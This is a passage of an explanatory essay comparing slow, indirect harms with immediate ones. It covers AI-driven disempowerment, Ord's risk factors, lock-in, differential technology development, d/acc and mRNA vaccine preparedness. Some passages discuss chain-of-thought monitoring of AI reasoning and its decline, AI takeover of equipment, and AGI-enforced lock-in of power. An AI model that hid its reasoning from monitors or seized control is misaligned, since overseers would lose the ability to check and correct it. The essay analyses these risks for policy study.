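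*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from several competing AI laboratories, universities and institutes, called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. It urged developers to consider how their design and training decisions affect it. Because the written steps are not a complete record of what a system computes, the paper treated them as one safeguard among others. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased.

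Developers could also build systems that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, which people cannot read directly. If such a design were 5 percent cheaper to run, each company would have a reason to adopt it. The design could then become locked in as engineers built software, chips and training methods to suit it.

Jedlička calls early decisions of this kind "foundational imprints" because their effects can persist in many later systems. Other examples include the choice of training data and whether developers let others download and modify a model. Kulveit and colleagues would go further and require AI systems or their outputs to be easy to understand, so that people could still navigate law, public institutions and science on their own. The choice is still open at least for readable reasoning, because developers know about the problem and some systems still write their reasoning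 in words.

### Evidence for and against

None of the three arguments has had a direct test, but each implies things that researchers could look for:

| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a risk factor | Countries with more AI-driven media or surveillance handle similar emergencies worse | AI improves warnings and cooperation by more than it harms them |
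| Accumulating disruptions | Failures spread to more sectors and take longer to repair | Societies recover faster as they adopt more AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | People's share of income falls, officials rarely overrule AI advice, and governments that need less from citizens ignore them more | People take decisions back from AI when it serves them badly, and keep their political rights even where few of them work |

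Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several other measures, including how much AI systems spend without supervision, how many major corporate decisions they make, and how complex legislation becomes. A rise in any one of these would not prove much on its own, since laws, for example, were growing longer well before anyone used AI to draft them.

In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4 percent in autumn 2023 to about 9 percent in mid-2025, and adoption has continued to rise since. But this share includes both firms that let AI make decisions, such as choosing suppliers, and firms that only use it for tasks such as drafting letters.

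The income data are also hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues describe workers' share of American income as remarkably stable for more than a century, but an official measure covering only non-farm businesses has fallen since about 2000, to roughly 54 percent in late 2025. AI cannot have caused most of that decline, which came before firms had language models. But the decline shows that workers' share can fall for many years without a political crisis large enough to reverse it, which is some evidence against expecting a quick correction.

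The evidence about individuals is more direct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could lead people to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over the period studied. If an assistant handled 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 severe cases a day. The study could assess only what people typed, not what they did afterwards.

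*Who's in Charge?* also suggests that if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, but produce work that reflects their own values less well, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. Nobody has yet measured such a drift.

People who are satisfied with an AI adviser may still be losing the ability to manage without it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models one person who relies on such an adviser. It compares what the person could originally have achieved alone, what they can now expect to achieve, and what they can still secure by their own choices, whatever the adviser tells them. Suppose someone could at first achieve 100 units alone. After years of good advice, they can expect 120, but only 60 if they have to ignore the adviser. Surveys of adoption or satisfaction would record the gain of 20 but not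 the loss of 40. Detecting the loss would require testing how well people and organisations still work without AI.

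## When a slow, indirect harm outweighs an immediate one

Someone who depends on an AI adviser loses nothing while the advice stays good. Many indirect harms likewise do damage only when some other threat arrives. A government with limited money may have to choose between preventing such a harm and preventing one that is already hurting people, so it needs a way to compare them.

### Measuring a risk factor

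Ord's concept of a risk factor puts direct and indirect harms on the same scale. In *The Precipice*, he measures a factor by how much the probability of existential catastrophe would change if the factor were weaker or stronger. Suppose tension between great powers runs from 0 to 10 and is now 3. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability of existential catastrophe this century at tension level *f*, with invented values of 15 percent for *P*(0), 16.5 percent for *P*(3) and 25 percent for *P*(10).

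| Measure | Calculation | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the factor now contributes | *P*(3) − *P*(0) | 1.5 percentage points |
| Risk it could still add | *P*(10) − *P*(3) | 8.5 percentage points |
| Effect of a small change | slope of *P* at level 3 | perhaps 0.8 points per level |

A technology that few people have adopted adds almost no risk now but could add a great deal if it spreads. By then, it may also be entrenched. The slope, which is how much the risk changes with a small change in a factor, is more useful to a charity or a small country, which can make only small changes. The same measures work for factors that lower the probability of catastrophe, which *Existential risk factor*, a short reference entry, calls security factors.

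In the 2020 podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, from 80,000 Hours, Ord estimated that eliminating the chance of great-power war would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He put the total risk at one in six, so war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. He estimated the risk from all natural causes, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000. He guessed that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor.

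These are one philosopher's judgements, and events can change them quickly. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that a great-power war within the decade seemed almost unthinkable. By early 2024, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he thought nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field.

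The contributions of different factors also overlap, so they do not have to add up to the total. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening and requires both a war and a breakdown in public trust. Either ending war or restoring trust would remove the whole 1 percent, and doing both would remove no more.

### Hazards and vulnerabilities

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) that research on existential risk concentrated too much on hazards, the events that set off a disaster. The damage also depends on vulnerability, which is how easily a hazard harms a society, and exposure, which is how much of the society it can reach. If a solar storm is the hazard, a shortage of spare transformers is a vulnerability, and the number of hospitals and water pumps that need the grid is part of the exposure. A government can reduce the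 vulnerability by buying spare transformers, even though it can't prevent the storm.

Analysts who look only for hazards will miss technologies that make a society fragile without starting a disaster. Liu, Lauta and Maas worried that success against the more spectacular hazards could leave such weaknesses in place or even worsen them.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) include response as a fourth element of risk, because an attempt to deal with a danger can also do harm. They criticise the habit of asking whether a single hazard could kill everyone, and would instead ask how much an event or process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given how vulnerable the world already is. A fairly small volcanic eruption, for example, could cause a global disaster if it cut off infrastructure that many other systems relied on.

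### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this comparison are invented. Technology D (for "direct") has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. Technology I (for "indirect") cannot cause one, but it makes society worse at handling other threats. Three threats may arise later, each independently and with a probability of 10 percent. Society fails to handle a threat 20 percent of the time without Technology I and 25 percent with it.

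If *t* is the probability that a threat arises, *q* the probability that the response fails, and *n* the number of threats, the chance of at least one unhandled threat is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *tq*)^*n*

This gives 5.9 percent without I and 7.3 percent with it. The difference of 1.43 percentage points is about 14 times D's risk.

Society might repair the damage before any of the threats arises. If *h* is the probability that the damage persists, I adds *h* × 1.43 points on average, which is more than D's 0.1 when *h* is above about 7 percent.

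The comparison is based on every unhandled threat being as harmful as the catastrophe D might cause. If only one in four is that harmful, *h* has to exceed about 27 percent for I to be worse. If fewer than about one in fifteen are that harmful, D is worse even if the damage from I is permanent.

### What makes an indirect harm large

The number of threats matters a great deal, because the same weakness can hamper the response to all of them.

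| Later threats | Unhandled threat without I | With I | Added risk compared with D | *h* at which I and D are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5 times | 20% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 14 times | 7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 22.4% | 41 times | 2.5% |

The size of an indirect harm also depends on which threats the technology makes worse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord said he found it hard to get a large risk out of two rare disasters happening together. He imagined a one-in-twenty chance of extreme climate change, which would multiply the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic by ten. He puts the baseline risk at about one in 10,000 per century, so the combination adds about 0.0045 percentage points. He thought a more likely route was that ordinary warming would strain governments enough to raise the biggest risks by about a tenth. *The Precipice* puts the risk from engineered pandemics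 at one in thirty, and a tenth of that is 0.33 percentage points, more than 70 times the increase from the two rare disasters. Ord added that researchers at CSER in Cambridge consider climate change a much bigger danger than he does, largely because of its indirect effects.

Lock-in matters because it makes damage persist. If society has a 10 percent chance of repairing the damage from I each year, the chance that the damage remains falls to 7 percent after about 25 years. If the later threat arose after that, I would be less dangerous than D. If switching costs and vested interests reduce the yearly chance of repair to 2 percent, the same decline takes about 130 years.

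Some indirect harms also persist because people neglect them or get no warning. An accident with D would produce victims, headlines and an inquiry, while I might cause no visible trouble until a response failed. Ord mentions a hypothesis that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control had the skills to manage a pandemic a generation ago but lost them through disuse. Even a disaster may not prompt a correction. Many people in biosecurity expected a burst of spending on biological defence after COVID-19, followed by neglect, but according to Ord, Britain and especially the United States spent disappointingly little from the start.

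The pandemic also showed that response capacity was improving. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, took about four years, while several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within one. An estimate of I's harm should therefore allow for other technologies that may offset it.

The harm that contributes more risk does not always deserve more money. Ord proposes dividing resources among risks in proportion to their size when nobody knows which are easier to reduce. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he hardly tries to estimate how easy each one is to reduce. Suppose the same budget could remove half of the risk from D or 2 percent of the risk from I. The first option prevents 0.05 percentage points of risk and the second about 0.03, so the money should go to D even though I is 14 times as dangerous. If I has been neglected, that may count in its favour, since the first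 people to work on a problem often find the cheapest improvements.

### Whether the effects wash out

A common objection is that later events will overwhelm the effects of almost anything people do. Extinction is supposed to be the exception because nobody can reverse it.

This objection is weaker against technology I than it first seems, because the damage has to last only until a threat arrives, which may take a few decades. Even a temporary weakness has a permanent result if it makes the response fail and that failure leads to extinction.

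The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more ambitious reply in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay about influencing the very long-term future. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be. Japan's two electrical frequencies meet the first condition but almost certainly not the other two.

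MacAskill prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Arthur's model fits this definition well, because A's chance of prevailing begins at 5/12 and becomes 0 or 1 once either technology has a large enough lead. But the definition is broader than economic lock-in, because a society can keep changing after lock-in and its members may not want to escape it. "Global value lock-in" occurs when powerful actors might have adopted many different values before a certain time, but afterwards all hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely to adopt others.

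Rulers have always died, misjudged events and lost wars, and MacAskill thinks advanced technology could remove these causes of change. His main example is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people do. A dominant government could train such a system and put it in control of police and military robots. The government could keep copies of the system in many places and consult the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers might also extend their own lives indefinitely or design successors who shared their values. Rivals could no longer overthrow them if one power dominated the world, or if defence became permanently easier than attack.

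Lock-in could begin well before all this technology exists. A government secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each step had a 10 percent chance of failing, the government would have a 59 percent chance of completing the first five steps, which would take 310 years, but it would eventually fall. If the chance of failure started at 10 percent and halved with each step, the government would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. The argument therefore depends on rulers continuing to get better at holding power, which past rulers have not managed for long.

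MacAskill also doubts that extinction is as special as the objection assumes. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives alien civilisations about an even chance of settling this part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply a less than one in four chance that human extinction would leave the region empty. Preventing extinction would therefore mainly affect which civilisation existed, so its value also depends on how the possible futures compare.

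MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through routes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a guess about technologies that nobody has built. It gives some reason to worry about present technologies that concentrate power or make surveillance routine, but hardly any reason to worry about entrenched standards such as keyboard layouts.

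*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that estimates of the value of preventing catastrophe are often too high, partly because they ignore background risk. If a civilisation has a one-in-six chance of ending in each century, cutting this century's risk by 1.43 percentage points extends its expected life by only about nine years. With a background risk of one in a thousand, the same cut adds about 1,400 years. Background risk also lowers the value of preventing D's catastrophe, so it does not change which technology is worse, but it weakens the case for prioritising the prevention of either technology's harm over helping people who are suffering now.

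### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people can foresee only a tiny part of what follows from their actions, a problem known as cluelessness. Delaying a stranger by a minute may change which children are born and everything those children later do. Hilary Greaves answered in 2016 that people can ignore such effects when making a choice, because good and bad ones are equally likely and cancel out on average. She thought the difficult cases were those where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

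Many of the technologies that can weaken a society's defences can also strengthen them, which makes them hard to judge. Links between power grids can supply emergency power or spread a blackout, and AI can find software flaws for defenders or attackers. Suppose technology I could either lower the rate of failed responses from 20 to 15 percent or raise it to 25 percent. If both outcomes are equally likely, technology I adds almost no risk on average. Even if its effects are permanent, it is worse than technology D only if the chance that it raises the failure rate is above about 54 percent.

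Indirect effects still matter despite our cluelessness about them. Banning D would also have consequences that nobody can foresee, including those of whatever people used in its place. An agency that considered only D's direct harm would be implicitly assuming that its other effects added up to zero. It is more useful to look for evidence of an effect's direction before estimating its size. For example, the American evidence on software is fairly clear in direction because Google could count memory errors before and after it changed programming languages. There is no comparable count for AI's effect on public trust.

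### Whether indirect harms are too easy to invent

Almost anything can look like a risk factor if someone adds enough causal steps. Poor schools might produce worse voters, who might elect worse leaders, who might mishandle a pandemic. Ord warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that people could use the concept to justify work they already wanted to do. They might then leave smaller, more neglected problems for general causes that already have plenty of support. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that a detailed story seems more likely because it is more vivid, although every added step makes it less likely.

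If an indirect harm depends on four steps, each with a 70 percent chance of following from the last, the harm has a 24 percent chance of happening. Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating disruptions from AI has many more steps. But a technology may cause harm by several separate routes, and the failure of one does not rule out the others.

Cremer and Kemp point out that supposedly direct risks also rely on speculation. Many researchers classify AI as a direct risk because they can imagine how it might kill everyone, but those accounts include unproven steps involving systems that do not exist. Cremer and Kemp think this has led the field to favour speculative dangers over better-documented ones such as climate change. They would prefer researchers to drop the sharp division between direct and indirect risks.

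Claims about slow, indirect harms should meet the same standard of evidence as claims about immediate ones. In Japan in 2011, engineers knew how much power the converters between the eastern and western grids could carry and how much the western utilities had to spare, so they could estimate how much spare power the frequency split kept from reaching the east. Anyone who claims that a technology will weaken "social resilience" should at least identify a response that would fail, the people who would carry it out and how the technology would hinder them.

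### What people owe to those harmed now

People poisoned by a technology today can point to their injuries and to the company responsible. The people whom a technology might harm slowly and indirectly are hard to identify, and some may not have been born. Many people feel a stronger duty to those being harmed now, particularly when their own government permits the harm.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes extinction bad. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that it would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Others count every life that might have existed as part of the loss. Cremer and Kemp warn that if the calculation includes enough possible future people, even a tiny chance of saving them can outweigh any present need. They suggest that researchers decide how plausible a risk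 must be before acting on it.

The choice can be difficult even without counting people not yet born. Suppose a direct harm will certainly kill 10,000 people this decade. Technology I does damage that has a 50 percent chance of persisting until a later threat arises, and if it persists, it adds 1.43 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the disaster would kill a million people, technology I causes about 7,000 deaths on average, fewer than the direct harm. If it would kall all 8 billion people alive, technology I causes about 57 million deaths on average. Whether technology I should take priority therefore depends mainly on how many people the disaster would kill, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

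### Who decides which risks to take

A decision to accept harm now for the sake of later safety affects people who may have had no part in it. Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk relies too heavily on what they call a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value and that people have an overriding duty to bring it about. Under an influential early definition from this approach, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to disagree. The approach also relies on a narrow version of consequentialism, the broad family of views that judge actions by their results, and only 23.6 percent of philosophers in one survey identified with any form of consequentialism.

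Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do in the name of survival. In the United States, the threat of sudden nuclear war helped justify giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. They cite a study of natural disasters in which countries whose leaders could use more emergency powers had more deaths, after allowing for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, but it counts against assuming that emergency powers save lives. A surveillance system built to catch makers of biological weapons could likewise help a government stay in power indefinitely, so that responding to one dependency would create another.

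Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers state their values openly, keep the study of how catastrophes happen separate from the ethics of what humanity should become, and let a wider public deliberate about which risks to accept. People with very different values can agree that a nuclear winter would be terrible, and much of the work on response capacity therefore does not require agreement on an ideal future.

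Public deliberation will not always favour acting on slow harms. Surveys on nuclear war found that people can fear a danger for years while ranking inflation as a higher priority. But leaving an indirect harm alone is also a decision by a small group, because the engineers and companies that choose a technology rarely consult the people it might endanger decades later.

### When the immediate harm should come first

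The immediate harm should usually come first when it is severe, well evidenced and cheap to stop. Doctors already knew by the 1920s that lead was poisonous, so the case for keeping it out of petrol didn't depend on any question about the long-term future. The immediate harm should also come first when society can easily repair the indirect damage later, or when nobody can tell whether the indirect effect is good or bad.

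An immediate disaster can itself be a risk factor. A war or a severe epidemic uses up money, exhausts hospitals and makes governments less willing to cooperate, so preventing one also protects a society's ability to respond to other threats. In the worked comparison, D's catastrophe has no such effects. If it raised the rate of failed responses afterwards, D's total risk would be higher than 0.1 percent.

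Putting the immediate harm first does not mean the indirect one can wait indefinitely. Suppose five more years of adoption would raise the chance that I's damage persists from 20 to 30 percent. The delay would add about 0.14 percentage points of risk, which is more than all of D's risk. An agency that worked only on D for those five years would therefore leave society in more danger than before, even if it eliminated D's risk.

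## Building defences and general capacity before they are needed

A society can keep a technology that weakens its defences and make up for the weakness in other ways. In the earlier comparison of direct and indirect harm, technology I raised the rate of failed responses from 20 to 25 percent. Faster vaccines, backup power or better-trained staff might bring the rate back to 20 percent. Most of this work has to happen before the threat arrives, when few people see a need for it.

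### Differential technology development

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom suggested trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. He hoped, for example, that engineers would have defences against nanotechnology weapons before many countries could build such weapons.

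Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues gave a fuller account in a 2022 preprint, which they wrote partly because only a small community had discussed the idea. They want funders and regulators to consider how technologies affect one another, as well as judging each one separately. They describe three types of technology that can reduce the risk from another:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology. Carbon capture equipment, for example, keeps a coal plant's carbon dioxide out of the air.
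- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the risky technology. A vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses would also protect people from a new member of the family made in a laboratory.
- Substitute technologies do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do for coal plants and memory-safe programming languages do for C.

Safety technologies are hard to add late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code. According to Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, the armed forces resented the locks, took many years to install them all and may have set the codes to all zeros.

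### Why the order of arrival matters

Bostrom also proposed the technology completion conjecture, which is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. If he is right, a ban can only postpone a dangerous technology.

Sandberg reviewed past bans on technologies and found that none was completely effective. They tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it and when one authority can decide. In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. But in the same decade the United States failed to stop strong encryption from spreading, because anyone could copy the code.

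Even if people eventually build every possible technology, they may be able to change the order in which they build them. Sandberg points out that vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages. If sailors had been vaccinating one another before they crossed the Atlantic, the Americas might have escaped some of the epidemics that followed.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and a complete defence against it in 30, and the annual chance of a catastrophe in between is 1 percent. The chance of a catastrophe during those ten years is 9.6 percent. Either bringing the defence forward by five years or delaying the dangerous technology by five years cuts this to 4.9 percent. Doing both closes the gap, even though people still build both technologies.

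Speeding up a defence usually takes less agreement than stopping a danger. If ten independent funders each have a 30 percent chance of supporting a good defensive project, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. If ten independent laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project to be safe, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will go ahead. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Speeding up a defence also tends to meet less resistance from researchers, who usually welcome new money and fight cuts.

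Sandberg's clearest example of deliberate ordering is quantum-resistant encryption, which mathematicians designed before anyone could build the quantum computers it guards against. But it protects people only once organisations adopt it, and they have been slow to do so.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more political version of this approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin agreed that technology has greatly improved human life and that delaying it is harmful, but he thought its direction mattered too. He wanted people to accelerate technologies that make defence easier than attack, an approach he called "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

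Vitalik Buterin argues that free societies do better where defence is easy. Switzerland, for example, could leave much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Buterin hopes that engineers can give other societies a similar advantage. He covers physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. His examples include air filters that slow any airborne disease and Community Notes, a system on X that adds corrections to posts when users from different political camps find the corrections helpful.

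Differential technology development focuses mainly on reducing risk, while Buterin also considers who gains power. He would therefore oppose a worldwide surveillance system even if it caught people making biological weapons. He is also more reluctant to slow technology down, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that slowing it has sometimes worked, as with limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not expect it to work forever.

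Buterin found the criticism from people working on AI safety most compelling. They said that if AI more capable than humans was only a few years away, there would be no time to build these defences, and governments would have to slow the dangerous work as well. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) offers two replies. The first is to make people legally liable for harm done with AI. This would include the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, giving them a reason to secure it.

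If that was not enough, he would support a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so the three bodies could not single out one company or country. They would still have enormous power, which fits poorly with the rest of his philosophy. Manufacturers would also have to build the mechanism into the chips before anyone knew whether it would be needed.

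### How mRNA vaccines were ready for an unknown virus

Buterin imagined a world where people could get a vaccine within a month of a pandemic starting. COVID-19 vaccines took much longer, but they arrived far sooner than most experts had expected, largely because of research on other diseases.

Vaccine manufacturers traditionally grow pieces of virus in chicken eggs or vats of cells and then purify them. A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine instead carries genetic instructions that the recipient's cells use to make a viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognise (Euronews, *آر إف كيه جونيور يسحب 500 مليون دولار من تمويل تطوير اللقاح*, 2025). To target a new virus, scientists change the instructions and keep most of the production process.

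The technology behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 took decades to develop. In 1990 researchers showed that mRNA injected into mice could make their muscles produce a protein. Such mRNA also triggered an immune reaction, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that changing one of its chemical building blocks prevented much of the inflammation. Other scientists developed tiny fat particles to carry genetic material into cells, and regulators first approved a drug that used them in 2018. In 2017 researchers studying MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, published a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response.

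Lalani and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2023) traced at least $337 million of US public money that went into mRNA vaccine research before the COVID-19 pandemic. The sources included the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Defense and BARDA, the agency that pays for medical defences against epidemics and attacks.

Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020 by American time. The vaccine from the American company Moderna then progressed as follows:

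| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna and government scientists settle the design | 13 January | 3 |
| Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 7 February | 28 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 66 |
| Trial with 30,000 people begins | 27 July | 199 |
| US regulators authorise emergency use | 18 December | 343 |

In the 2003 SARS outbreak, government scientists took about 20 months to get from a genetic sequence to a first vaccine trial. Two companies moved faster against COVID-19 using different methods, and both gave their first trial doses on 16 March 2020. Moderna used mRNA, while the Chinese company CanSino used a harmless virus to carry the genetic instructions, as it had in an earlier Ebola vaccine. Both could adapt an existing method to a new disease, and both benefited from what scientists already knew about coronaviruses.

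### The steps that stayed slow

Four fifths of the 343 days came after the first dose. Researchers had to find a safe dose, recruit volunteers, wait until enough of them caught the disease and watch for side effects. Moderna's first result from the large trial was based on 95 cases of COVID-19, 90 of them among people who had received a placebo. By the time regulators authorised the vaccine, countries had reported about 1.7 million deaths from the disease.

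Production and distribution took even longer. Rich countries ordered most of the early supply, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. Spare factories, plans for running trials quickly and agreements on sharing doses might have helped more than another year of pre-pandemic laboratory research, which would have made little difference to this.

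The early research was still very good value. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that all COVID-19 vaccines together prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. If the early mRNA research was responsible for preventing only 1 percent of those deaths, it cost about $2,400 per life saved. Adding the $31.6 billion that the US government spent on mRNA vaccines during the pandemic, mostly to buy doses, raises the figure to about $230,000. These figures make public research look somewhat better value than it was, because they leave out what governments spent on other methods that failed.

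Capacity built in advance works best against new threats that resemble old ones. COVID-19 was fairly easy to make a vaccine for. Scientists have known the genetic sequence of HIV since the 1980s and can make mRNA for its proteins, but they still have no HIV vaccine, because the virus changes quickly and most of its weak points are hidden from the immune system.

### American cuts to mRNA research

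In May 2025 the US health department cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). In August it cancelled 22 BARDA projects worth nearly $500 million. The department kept its other mRNA work and let a few late-stage contracts finish.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines carried more risks than benefits and that the department would support vaccines that kept working as viruses mutated. Protection against COVID-19 infection weakened as the virus changed, though protection against severe illness lasted better. But manufacturers can update mRNA vaccines faster than most other kinds, which is a strong reason to keep the technology available for a pandemic. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University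 of Minnesota, said he doubted he had seen a more dangerous public health decision in his 50 years in the field, according to Euronews.

Marty Makary, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave a different reason in February 2026. He supported mRNA vaccines but said their makers had earned over $50 billion and "can fund their own research", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026). This is reasonable for an ordinary flu vaccine, which companies can sell every winter, but much less convincing for bird flu, because a company may never find a buyer for its vaccine if no pandemic occurs.

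Companies also need to believe that regulators will consider their products fairly. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials and blamed growing opposition to immunisation among US officials. In February the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, but reversed its decision a week later. An FDA panel has since backed the vaccine unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

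Other funders have replaced little of the money. Undark reports that Moderna is receiving $54 million from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership. That is 7 percent of the cancelled contract. Weissman told Undark that private money had helped with some very specific projects but was "very minor" overall.

### Adapting to technology that has already spread

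A society can prepare for the misuse of its own technologies, just as vaccine research prepares it for a threat from outside. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that most plans for managing advanced AI try to control which systems companies build and who can use them. This becomes harder as training costs fall. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

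They define societal adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Efforts to adapt can take effect at three points, which they illustrate with criminals who use AI to write convincing emails and steal a company's secrets:

| Type of measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use harder or less attractive | The company hides its employees' contact details |
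| Defence | Makes the attempt less likely to succeed | It trains staff to recognise fake emails |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after a success | It keeps false documents among the real ones to mislead the thieves |

If each of the three measures in the example worked half the time, independently of the others, only one attack in eight would do its full damage. In practice, the share could be higher, because attackers who get past one defence may be skilled enough to get past the others too.

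Bernardi and colleagues say that society must repeatedly look for new risks, choose responses and check whether they worked. They call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". They recommend that AI companies release powerful systems in stages, so that others have time to adapt. They also recommend that governments require companies to report incidents and to let outside experts examine their systems.

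Their paper helps people think of possible measures but, as they say, does not assess whether particular ones are worthwhile. Adaptation can also be slow. Britain took decades to act effectively against smoking after doctors established that it was deadly.

### Reserves, manual fallbacks, drills and monitoring

Some of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues list would help in almost any emergency. Backup power keeps a hospital running after a cyberattack, a storm or an earthquake. There is some evidence that such measures work, though much of it comes from single events.

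Manual fallbacks proved useful in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers disabled the grid's control software and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. They could do this because the older equipment still had manual switches that they knew how to use. A fully automated grid might have taken longer to restore.

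The Japanese tsunami of March 2011 showed the value of drills. Schools in the city of Kamaishi had practised running to high ground, and nearly all of their roughly 3,000 pupils survived. At Okawa elementary school, farther south, the emergency plan did not name a suitable refuge. Teachers kept the children in the playground for most of an hour, and 74 of the school's 108 pupils died. The two places also differed in geography, so the drills may not explain the whole difference in survival.

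Monitoring gives a society more time to respond to an outbreak. If the number of infections doubles every four days, detecting the outbreak eight days earlier means that only a quarter as many people are infected at that point. In February 2020, researchers on the Seattle Flu Study, who had been collecting nasal swabs to track influenza, tested some of them for the new coronavirus without official approval and discovered that it was already spreading locally. At the time, faults in the government's own test were holding back public laboratories. Seattle benefited from having experts outside the government who had their own equipment and were willing to disagree with officials.

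The best figures on cost come from natural disasters. The US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that federal grants for reducing disaster damage had saved $6 for every dollar spent, and that modern building codes saved $11. Nobody can calculate a similar ratio for a threat that has never occurred, because these figures depend on estimating how often familiar dangers such as floods, high winds and earthquakes happen.

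### Preparedness that decayed or failed

Reserves are easy to cut because cutting them has no visible effect at first. In 2006 California spent about $200 million on mobile hospitals and stocks of ventilators and masks. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state gave them up in 2011 to save $5.8 million a year. Keeping them until the Covid-19 pandemic would have cost about $52 million more.

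Reserve capacity may fail when it is needed, even if it has been maintained. From 2012 the US government paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for emergencies. When the factory began making COVID-19 vaccines, it had serious contamination problems. By a congressional count, nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had to be destroyed or was never usable.

Preparedness scores can miss problems like these. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first with 83.5 points out of 100, Britain second, and New Zealand 35th with 54. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported about 2,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people and New Zealand about 10.

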